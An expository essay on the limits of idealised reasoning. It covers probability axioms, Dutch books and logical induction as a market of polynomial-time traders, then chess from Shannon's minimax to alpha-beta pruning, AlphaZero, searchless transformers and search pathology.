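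Mathematicians lacked a single set of definitions, and they missed it most when dealing with events of probability zero. Suppose a point falls at random on a globe, with equal chances for equal areas, and we learn that it landed exactly on the Greenwich meridian. How likely is it to be within 30 degrees of the equator? If we picture the meridian as a very thin wedge between two lines of longitude, the answer is 1/2, because half the globe's surface lies in that band. If we picture it as a very thin strip of constant width, the answer is 1/3, because the band covers 60 of the meridian's 180 degrees. Both shapes shrink to the same line, but Kolmogorov's definition of conditional probability makes the answer depend on the family of events to which the line belongs, so each answer is right for its own way of slicing the globe. He also showed when infinitely many random quantities can fit together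 in one model, a result that the theory of random processes needs.

Kolmogorov's axioms added a great deal to the study of infinite collections of events but almost nothing to the arithmetic of dice, insurance or measurement error. This matters because the AI researcher Nate Soares cites Kolmogorov as a precedent for formal work on agent design.

### From chance to belief

Kolmogorov connected his axioms to experience through frequencies, but Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had already begun to connect probability to belief through betting. On their approach, a person's credence in A (her degree of belief) is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 unit if A is true and nothing otherwise. If she has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, she will pay 1.10 for the two tickets together. Exactly one will pay out, so she loses 0.10 whatever happens.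 Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that anyone whose credences are incoherent, meaning that they break the probability axioms, is vulnerable to one. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (Konek 2022) starts from this result.

The axioms involve at least four idealisations when read as rules for belief. The believer has an exact number for every claim, a list of possibilities that never needs a new entry, and credences that add up even over infinite lists. She is also logically omniscient, meaning she is certain of every logical truth and sees every consequence of her beliefs.

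The last of these is the hardest to give up. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd decimal digit of π would sensibly give a probability of 1/10 to the claim that it is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this digit as an example in *Logical Induction*. If the claim is true, arithmetic guarantees it, so it holds in every possible case in which 1 + 1 = 2. By the axioms, a claim can't be more probable than something it implies, so the claim about the digit must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If the claim is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and the claim has probability 0. The axioms therefore rule out 1/10, even for someone who can't yet work out whether the probability should be 0 or 1.

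However, this follows only if the probabilities must respect logical relations between sentences. Kolmogorov's axioms apply to sets of outcomes, and we choose the outcomes. We could list ten, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and give each a probability of 1/10. All three axioms hold, although nine of the outcomes are impossible. The problem arises when we assign probabilities to sentences and require logically equivalent sentences to have the same probability.

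The more logic we build into the axioms, the more they demand of a reasoner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, some versions of the axioms for belief require certainty only about the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), others about all logical truths, and others about every necessary truth. The weakest version allows a probability of 1/10 for the digit. Even that version is demanding, because a formula built from 100 basic claims has about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values, and nobody knows a method that always avoids checking an enormous number of them.

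The betting argument also looks weaker here. Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense just by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. Anyone who has looked up a remote digit of π, for example, can take money from a sensible person who hasn't. Leonard Savage, one of the main founders of the theory of rational belief and choice, observed in 1967 that obeying the theory would mean computing such a digit before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

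### Relaxing the axioms while keeping the logic

De Finetti rejected countable additivity and kept only finite additivity. His standard example is a lottery over all positive whole numbers in which every ticket has the same chance. Countable additivity rules this out because the chances would add up to zero if each ticket had a chance of zero, and to infinity if each had any larger chance. With only finite additivity, each ticket can have a chance of zero while the chance that some ticket wins is 1.

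This freedom leads to some odd conclusions. Suppose two people each hold the winning number from a separate lottery of this kind. Whatever number the first person sees on her ticket, only finitely many numbers are as small or smaller, so she becomes certain that the second person's number is larger. If the second person looks first, he becomes certain that hers is larger.

Results about finitely many events, including Bayes's theorem and Bernoulli's, survive. Under the strong law of large numbers, the share of heads in an endless series of fair tosses settles at one half with probability 1. This law normally relies on countable additivity, but its practical content survives too. Jaroslav Hájek and Alfréd Rényi proved an inequality in 1955 which implies that the chance of the share straying more than ε from one half at any point between toss n and a later toss N is at most 1/(2nε²), however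 large N is. If n is half a million, the chance that the share falls outside 49–51% at any point between then and toss N is therefore at most 1%. The strong law is a convenient summary of these finite results, much as Norton treats the sharp jump in his curves.

The assumption that people have exact degrees of belief can also be relaxed. If a bag holds coloured balls in unknown proportions, someone might pay up to 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if a red ball is drawn, sell the same ticket for no less than 0.6, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Theories of imprecise probability, which Peter Walley developed at length in 1991, represent this person by the set of all exact probability functions that fit her prices. She avoids a sure loss as long as at least one function fits, and the theory reduces to the exact one as the gap between her buying and selling prices closes.

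A reasoner with imprecise probabilities can no longer rank every pair of options, and learning can make her vaguer. Suppose she gives a fair coin a probability of exactly 1/2 for heads, and has no idea about an unrelated claim A, so she assigns it every probability from 0 to 1. A reliable friend who has seen the coin tells her either that "heads" and A are both true or both false, or that exactly one of them is true. In the first case her new probability for heads equals her probability for A, and in the second it equals 1 minus that. Either way, it now ranges from 0 to 1. Imprecise probabilities also don't help with the claim about a digit of π, because if each function in the set is consistent with logic, they all give the claim the same probability, either 0 or 1.

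The assumption of a fixed list of possibilities is harder to remove. An astronomer trying to explain Mercury's orbit in 1880 could have divided her belief between the planet Vulcan, a ring of dust near the Sun and a change to Newton's exponent, but not general relativity, which nobody had proposed yet. She could have kept some probability for "something else", and the axioms would still have applied. But "something else" makes no definite prediction about Mercury, so she couldn't have worked out how much an observation should raise or lower its probability.

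### Being nearly coherent

If nobody obeys the axioms exactly, it would help to know that obeying them more closely is better. Suppose a person has credences x in A and y in not-A. Her sure loss per unit staked is the difference between x + y and 1. This loss shrinks smoothly to zero as she approaches coherence, so for fixed stakes the limit is regular and the error term is exact. But small errors add up across many claims. Suppose 100 evenly matched runners enter a race with one winner. Someone who gives each runner a 2% chance of winning is only one percentage point too high on each, but she will pay 2 units for a full set of tickets worth 1.

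The philosophers Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona argue that approximate coherence is also valuable for accuracy. For the credences of 0.6 and 0.5, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. We can score inaccuracy by adding the squares of the gaps between each credence and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Moving to the coherent pair lowers the score from 0.41 to 0.405 if A is true, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if A is false. Moving only halfway also lowers the score in both cases, and it cuts the sure loss from 0.10 to 0.05. Staffel proved that incoherent credences can always be nudged towards coherence in a way that makes them more accurate and less open to exploitation.

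Konek accepts the strategy but objects to its second half. He agrees that vulnerability to a Dutch book reveals that credences are needlessly bad guides to action, but thinks the size of the possible loss is a poor measure of how bad they are, because most people never meet a bookmaker who takes the worst possible set of bets. He replaces this measure with a scoring rule of the kind used for accuracy. If the rules for accuracy and practical value are similar enough, some small change to the credences is sure to improve both.

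Boris Babic has a more basic worry, that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck. Suppose one person has credences of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A, and another has 0.1 and 0.95. The second is closer to coherence, but if A is true, the first is far more accurate, with an inaccuracy score of 0.05 against 1.71. Staffel's result compares a person's credences with certain improved versions of them and doesn't rank two different people.

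A proof that more accurate probabilities exist doesn't help a reasoner who hasn't done the deduction. Someone who gives each of the ten possible values of a digit of π a probability of 1/10 would become more accurate by shifting probability towards the true value. But the proof doesn't show which value that is, and if she could easily work it out, she wouldn't need the advice.

### Hacking and Garber on limited deduction

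Ian Hacking replied to Savage in 1967 with a "slightly more realistic" theory of personal probability. In the standard theory, a claim has probability zero if logic rules it out. Hacking replaced logical possibility with personal possibility. Roughly, a claim is possible for a person unless she knows that it is false, and she needn't know everything that follows from what she knows. She has to respect an implication only after she notices it. She can give the digit claim a probability of 1/10 before she computes the digit and 0 or 1 afterwards.

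Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal responded to what became known as the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour had raised in 1980. If a claim E is already certain, so that P(E) = 1, then the probability of a theory T given E is just the probability of T, and E can't raise it. Yet physicists counted Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds as strong evidence for general relativity, although astronomers had known the figure for decades.

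Garber suggested that physicists instead learned in 1915 that the theory implies the 43 arcseconds. He added a new basic sentence to the language for each claim of the form "T implies E", and let it have a probability between 0 and 1. The reasoner is still omniscient about "and", "or" and "not", and she must give probability 0 to the combination of T, "T implies E" and not-E, but she can otherwise be unsure what follows from what.

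Suppose a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.1 before anyone has done the calculation. She thinks it has a 90% chance of yielding the right figure for Mercury if it is the true theory of gravity, and a 30% chance of doing so by luck if it is false. When the calculation succeeds, her probability rises by Bayes's theorem to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 0.25. So discovering a purely mathematical fact can confirm a physical theory, as it did historically.

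Both proposals allow uncertainty about logic but give little guidance on how to handle it. Before the digit of π is calculated, Hacking's theory permits a probability of 9/10 as readily as 1/10. Garber's leaves the physicist's 90% and 30% up to her. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about methods that wait for a proof before imposing a constraint, and their own theory is meant to identify which probabilities are reasonable in the meantime.

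### Logical induction as a market

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them as proofs come in. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in 2016. *Math for AI safety*, a 2026 survey, offers it as one answer to how an agent should treat claims it has neither proved nor disproved.

The method treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and Pₙ(φ) is the share's price on day n. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. In the standard example, the theorems known on day n are those with proofs of at most n characters from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

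A trader in this theory is a computer program that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. For example, one trader might compare the price of each sentence with that of its double negation, then buy the cheaper and sell the more expensive. A trader must produce its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't cause an abrupt switch from buying to selling.

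We need a way to value a trader's shares in sentences not yet proved or disproved before we can say whether it beats the market. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Each assignment gives a possible value for the trader's holdings. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit, over all days and all these assignments, but its possible gains don't.

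Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. From that day on, its holdings gain 50 cents a day in every truth assignment not yet ruled out, so it exploits the market.

Valuing shares by assignments also lets traders profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this distinguishes logical induction from a simple market on what is provable. Let φ and ψ be unprovable sentences for which "φ or ψ" is a theorem. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the theorem is proved, the shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining assignment, although none of them ever pays out. If the market repeats this pricing mistake for ever, traders can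 exploit it.

A sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit is called a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents this single condition as the source of all the theory's results. The condition is weaker than the Dutch book condition in two ways. First, the bookmaker is a program with limited time rather than a person who may know any logical fact. Second, one sure loss is no longer a sign of irrationality. A reasoner with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A may lose 10 cents today, as long as she doesn't keep making errors that a program could spot and profit from without limit.

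### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets this condition, and they give an algorithm for computing it.

The simplest case has one trader and one sentence. Suppose that at price p the trader wants to buy 0.7 − p shares, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. The market sets the price at 70 cents, where the trader wants no shares. If the trader would buy at any price, the market sets the price at $1, where a share can't gain value. A price at which the trader can't profit always exists if its demand changes continuously with the price. A discontinuous trader could make money at every price on the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents", by buying whenever the price was below 50 cents and selling whenever it wasn't. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high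 ones must do neither at some price in between.

With many sentences, the market has to find all the prices at once, since a trader's orders for one share may depend on the prices of others. The rule is to add the number of shares the trader wants to the current price, and to keep the result between 0 and 1:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, price of φ + shares of φ wanted))

This moves prices in the direction the trader pushes them. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. The exact prices might not be fractions, so the algorithm searches for fractions close enough that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Over all days this adds up to less than $1.

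The algorithm must still find one set of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, so it combines all these traders into a "trading firm". It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, cuts off any program that exceeds its limit, and lets the kth trader join on day k. The firm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. A subroutine scales down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than b, and the firm gives the copy a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights shrink fast enough to keep the firm's total possible loss finite. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm would exploit it too, because a small fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. But the algorithm sets prices that keep the firm from gaining more than $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

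### What logical inductors learn

Most of the theorems have proofs of the same form. If the prices lacked some desirable property, a trader could exploit the defect for unlimited profit, which the condition rules out.

One theorem is that the price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If the price kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40 for ever, a trader could buy low and sell high each time. The full proof replaces these sharp thresholds with continuous ones. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices are coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the deductive process can refute, and for two sentences that can't both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. The probability axioms for sentences therefore hold in the limit, just as Newton's equations follow from Einstein's in the limit of low speeds and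 weak gravity.

Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve on its own. Someone who gives every sentence a probability of 0 until she sees a proof, and then gives it 1, will eventually be right about every theorem. Logical inductors do better because they recognise patterns before they find the proofs. If a program can quickly write down a list of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability a logical inductor gives the nth theorem on the nth day, tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

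For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Each individual case can be proved by running the program. After enough cases have been proved, a logical inductor assigns a probability near 1 to "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" by day n at the latest, even if computing that output takes vastly longer. It also learns to assign the three possible outputs probabilities that add up to nearly 1, before it can predict which output is correct. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

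Some patterns are only statistical, and for these the theory gives the answer of 1/10 for a digit of π. In a series of digits too far out for any feasible method to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents if every method that the traders could use to pick out positions finds a 7 one time in ten in the long run. A trader could exploit the bias in any other price. Each price moves to 0 or $1 when the deductive process settles the digit. Nobody has proved that the far digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, so the answer of 1/10 is conditional on their being so.

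Logical inductors are also calibrated, though with a qualification. Among the sentences in a quickly written list that had a price near 80 cents on their own day, the proportion that are true settles near 80% if it settles at all. It may never do so. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of π decides every sentence in a cluster. A probability of 50% is right for each sentence, yet it looks far too low after a billion true sentences in a row, and far too high after the next false cluster. If the selected sentences are spaced widely enough for a polynomial-time program to check each answer before the next prediction is due, the average bias does tend to zero.

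The remaining results concern the reasoner's beliefs about itself. A logical inductor learns its own current probabilities to within a vanishing error. Its probability for the sentence "my probability for this sentence will be below 80% on day n" settles so close to 80% that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs. Its probability for φ, on the assumption that it will later give φ more than 95%, is at least about 95%, even if it now considers φ unlikely. The theorem blurs the 95% threshold slightly, so that the reasoner can still distrust its future self about paradoxical sentences like the one above. Gödel's theorems rule out strong forms of self-trust for systems that rely on proof alone.

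Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers wanted from a reasoner uncertain about logic. Their algorithm has 12 of them, although they built in only two, computability and resistance to exploitation. They take this as evidence that their condition captures part of what good reasoning is. It is reasonable evidence, and supporters of ordinary probability theory argue in the same way from the Dutch book theorem. But many of the 12 properties hold only eventually, and a person choosing a method of reasoning also wants to know how long that takes.

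### Slow computation and missing error bounds

The algorithm is far too slow to use. It tries sets of prices one after another, and for each set it checks the trading firm's gains under every relevant assignment of truth values. With 20 sentences priced to the nearest cent, there would be about 10⁴⁰ combinations to try. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also has no way to choose which questions to spend computation on, as Savage's problem about the cost of computing a digit requires.

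A logical inductor is faster than deduction when time is measured in days, but the algorithm may need immense computation for each day. If the proofs of a list of theorems grow fast enough, the algorithm will still eventually be faster than the deductive process in real time. For the moderate cases that people care about, it would probably be quicker to run the slow program and look at the output.

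The lack of guarantees for any particular day is a deeper problem than the running time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. The prices could be zero for every sentence on day 23, or arbitrary for the first billion years, and the logical induction criterion would still hold. Their algorithm does produce specific prices, but the theorems don't establish how good those prices are on day 23, whereas we have a formula for the error for a pendulum swinging through 20 degrees.

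No computable formula of this kind exists for logical inductors in general. Suppose we could calculate, for each sentence of arithmetic, a day after which its price stays within 25 cents of the limit. We could then use the price on that day to sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this if arithmetic is consistent. The prices also converge only one sentence at a time, like the clock readings in Ehlers's limit. On any day, the algorithm gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many theorems still have a price of zero.

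Logical induction therefore removes the assumption of logical omniscience but adds another idealisation, that the reasoner has unlimited time. As a check on the probability axioms, it shows that a reasoner who starts without logical omniscience can approach coherence, and can meanwhile assign sensible probabilities to the possible values of a digit of π. It doesn't show how far a bounded agent is from coherence at any given time.

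Some results fail even when the reasoner has unlimited time. Many writers have wanted a reasoner that becomes certain of a general law of arithmetic as it checks more and more cases, but no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit. A logical inductor learns to expect that a search for a contradiction in arithmetic will fail for any length of time we can specify, but its probability that arithmetic is consistent stays below 1 even in the limit.

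Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show how general the obstacle is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted computable probabilities over a language rich enough for science. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 theory, a leading one for such languages, gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic, however complicated, can define such probabilities. If one did, a formula could also pick out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, as those with probability 1, which Alfred Tarski showed is impossible. The most natural repair Mercier and colleagues offer, replacing truth with provability, makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

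The limiting prices of a logical inductor are in the same position. They avoid the first result because they give probability 1 only to what is provable, and a program can approach them but never compute them to a known accuracy. A machine that must answer now can use only its current prices, which may be incoherent.

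## Perfect chess and practical chess programs

A logical inductor is an unbounded solution, meaning a fully specified procedure that would solve a problem given unlimited computation. Chess also has an unbounded solution that is just as impossible to run, but programmers have since built machines that play far better than any human. Supporters of formal work on agent design cite this as a precedent, so it matters what the unbounded solution contributed to those machines.

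### Searching to the end of the game

The perfect player uses minimax, a rule for choosing a move when an opponent will reply. The mathematician Claude Shannon illustrated it in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) with a position in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Each of the nine resulting positions has a score, and higher scores are better for White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White should play the first. In a longer tree, we start from the final positions and work backwards, taking the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is.

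If the tree runs to the end of every possible game, the only scores we need are +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Under the rules Shannon used, a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so it can't go on for ever. With best play, every position is therefore a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon imagined that two players who could see the whole tree would look at the pieces for a moment, and then one of them would resign or offer a draw.

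Nobody knows whether perfect play would lead to a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon suspected a draw because masters draw so often, as they did in 25 of the 34 games in the championship match between Capablanca and Alekhine. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million of these a second would take about 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose its first move. Shannon wrote "over 10⁹⁰ years", which is true but far below the actual figure. He also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, but it would need about 10⁴³ entries.

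Programmers have used the same backward reasoning to solve every ending with seven or fewer pieces, but a game starts with 32. *How to program a never-losing chess engine* (Romano, 2026) gives a minimax algorithm that would find a never-losing strategy if one exists, but claims only that this is possible in theory.

We can still prove some things about perfect play without running the search. Shannon showed that if players were allowed to pass, White could always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either.

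### Poe's argument that no machine could play

More than a century earlier, Edgar Allan Poe had argued in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* that no machine could play chess. He was writing about the Turk, a mechanical figure that the showman Johann Maelzel exhibited in America, and he correctly concluded that a man was hidden inside. He reasoned that a machine like Charles Babbage's calculating engine can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he thought, no particular second move follows from the first, and the opponent is free to move as he likes.

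The rules of chess don't determine which move to make, but minimax selects one by a procedure as mechanical as long division. The machine doesn't have to predict the opponent's reply, because minimax accounts for every possible one.

Poe's essay, printed in the Southern Literary Messenger in 1836, also pointed out that the Turk sometimes lost. Poe thought a real machine would always win, because the principle that let it win one game could be extended to win them all. Shannon called this a non sequitur. Poe's argument is wrong about any machine with limited time, though it is nearly right about the unbounded solution. A search that reaches the end of every game plays perfectly in all positions, but even a perfect player can't force a win from a drawn one.

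In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built the first real counterexample to Poe's claim, a machine that played king and rook against king and always forced checkmate. It followed explicit rules, which are enough for such a simple ending, and did not use minimax.

### Shannon's two practical designs

Shannon's first design, which he called type A, searches every line of play to a fixed depth, scores the final positions with a rough evaluation function, and applies minimax to those scores. His sample function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each pawn weakness, such as two pawns on the same file, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The king counts 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else.

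Shannon expected a type A program to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which takes over 16 minutes per move at a million positions a second. The program would also stop in the middle of exchanges. If the last move it considers is White's capture of a queen, White appears to be nine points ahead, even though Black is about to take a queen back.

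Shannon's type B design follows each line until the position is quiet, going at least two moves deep and at most about ten. It skips moves that look pointless and gives priority to checks, captures and threats. Shannon took this approach from human players. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud. In one case, the master considered only 16 lines and 44 positions before choosing a move.

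Shannon's evaluation function measures something different from the perfect player's score. The perfect score has only three values, and it is 0 for every drawn position, even if White is a pawn ahead. Shannon's function counts the extra pawn in White's favour because it makes a win more likely against an opponent who makes mistakes. Shannon thought this was right, since some wins are easy and others very difficult, which doesn't matter to players who never err. In this respect the perfect player is less useful than a good practical one. If the starting position is a draw, the perfect player has no reason to prefer one drawing move to another, so it may choose one that gives a weak opponent an easy game.

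### Pruning and learned evaluation

Programmers soon found a way to skip most of the tree and still get the same answer. Suppose White has worked out that the first move in Shannon's small tree guarantees +1, and then finds that one of Black's replies to the second move scores −7. White can reject the second move without scoring the other two replies, because Black will choose −7 or something worse for White. White can also reject the third move as soon as one reply scores −6. If White happens to check these two replies first, White scores five positions instead of nine.

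This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analysed it in 1975. If there are b moves in every position and the search goes an even number d of half-moves deep, plain minimax scores bᵈ positions, and alpha-beta needs as few as

2b^(d/2) − 1

For three moves by each side, with 30 choices at every turn, alpha-beta pruning can cut the number of positions to examine from 729 million to about 54,000. The reduction is this large only if the program looks at the best moves first, but programmers have found good ways to guess which those are. At best, the program can search twice as deep in the same computing time.

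According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, most early programmers preferred type B programs, even though these could discard a strong move that looked bad. In the 1970s, faster computers and more efficient searching made type A programs stronger. Most programs today are closer to type A but follow some lines further than others.

IBM's Deep Blue was of this mixed kind. In 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, becoming the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion in a match. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported that it had 480 purpose-built chips and searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position.

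AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned to evaluate positions by playing 44 million games against itself. Its neural network estimates the likely result from a given position and assigns each move a probability of being worth playing. The program then builds a tree of possible continuations, spending most of its time on moves that the network favours or that have turned out well so far. It scores a move by averaging the estimates for the positions that follow, rather than by taking strict maximums and minimums. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

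Stockfish has caught up since then. It still uses alpha-beta, but a neural network now helps it evaluate positions (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025). Its main rival is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives their Elo ratings in April 2026 as 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, report that a new network design added over 100 points to Leela's strength and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish.

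### Playing without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a program could play chess while barely looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to score the legal moves in each position, about 15 billion moves in all. This would have taken one copy of Stockfish 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use, to predict the scores. The program plays the legal move with the best predicted score.

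The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. Memorisation can't explain that rating, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2,299. The table gives ratings from the tournament the researchers ran.

| Program | Without search | With search |
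|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds a move | – | 2,935 |

Without search, AlphaZero and Leela each chose the move that led to the position its network scored highest. A fairly small search of 400 simulations a move added 478 points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's. Larger searches add more, with diminishing returns. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, at under five seconds a move on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

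Searchless networks have improved since 2024, but it is unclear how good they are by human standards. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call them master-level and think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. The only results against humans come from fast online games and an exhibition, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), in which one of Leela's networks won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. Nobody has tested these networks in slow tournament games.

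Miłosz and colleagues further trained the network from that exhibition by having it play itself without search. It solved 94.9% of a large set of puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength hardly changed. A version trained only on puzzles improved most at solving them but lost about 260 rating points in actual play.

These networks still depend on search, because they learned from programs that search. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer copied Stockfish, and Leela's networks learn from the moves its tree search examined most. Some researchers think the networks also look ahead internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs in 2024 that one of Leela's networks represents good future moves and uses them to choose the current one, though *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* disputes that this amounts to search. Either way, a program can play very well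 without following the perfect player's procedure during the game, though the strongest programs still search.

### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Around 1980 Dana Nau and Don Beal independently showed that in some games a deeper search does not give better moves, although it seems obvious that it should. Nau called this pathology.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that every position offers two moves, no game is drawn, and the evaluation function gets 10% of positions wrong at random, calling a win a loss or the reverse. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. To recognise a lost position by looking one move ahead, the program has to judge both of those positions correctly, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. It recognises 93% of won positions, but this isn't enough to offset its errors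 on lost ones. If the share of lost positions is the same at every depth, it must be 38%, and the overall error rate then rises from 10% to 12% when the program looks one level ahead, 14% at two levels and 25% at six.

The errors disappear if the search reaches the end of the game, because the final results need no evaluation. Before that point, each extra level brings a program in this model closer to the perfect player's procedure but makes its judgements less like the perfect player's. While errors are still rare, each further pair of levels multiplies them by about 1.5, so the evaluation function would have to make about a third fewer mistakes with each pair to keep the error rate from rising.

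Nau also found pathology in a game that people could play. Two players take turns cutting up a board of random 1s and 0s, one vertically and the other horizontally, and throw away part of it each time. The last square decides who wins. Programs that searched deeper played this game worse. When Nau instead filled the board so that neighbouring squares tended to have similar values, the pathology went away.

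Chess is more like the second version. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still winning after a few more sensible moves, so nearby positions tend to have the same result, and a reasonable evaluation function is seldom wrong about one-sided positions. Evaluation also tends to be more reliable deeper in the tree, because threats turn into captured pieces and some lines end in checkmate, which the program can score without error. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson tested the effect of depth by playing versions of his program Belle that searched to different depths against one another. Each extra half-move of search added roughly 200 rating points.

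Nau and four colleagues reported in 2010 that even two simple chess endings contain positions where looking further ahead leads to worse decisions. DeepMind's researchers suggested that AlphaZero's averaging helps with this problem, because errors in many positions tend to cancel out, while minimax passes the largest errors up to the top of the tree.

### Different ways to cut an ideal short

Minimax is optimal in chess but unusable, while searching a limited number of moves ahead and then applying a simple evaluation function works quite well. A natural explanation is that practical programs succeed because they approximate the perfect player. *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, a post by the forum writer nostalgebraist, rejects explanations of this type, although mainly for ideal rules that search over all possible strategies. The post began as a comment on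 *Embedded World-Models*, an essay about agents that are smaller than their world, and another commenter replied with the chess example.

nostalgebraist answered that we can describe the same optimum in many ways, each giving a different series of approximations. All of them reach the optimum eventually, so the fact that a method is a shortened version of the optimum can't explain why it works better than the others. nostalgebraist's illustration was the many infinite series for π. Leibniz's series is

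π = 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …

The first four terms add up to 2.895, an error of about 0.25. In 1706 John Machin used a different formula:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)

where arctan x = x − x³/3 + x⁵/5 − x⁷/7 + …

With four terms for each arctan, eight in all, Machin's formula gives 3.1415918, which is less than a millionth too small. Leibniz's series has the same limit, but after eight terms it is still off by 0.12, and it would need more than a million terms to match Machin's accuracy.

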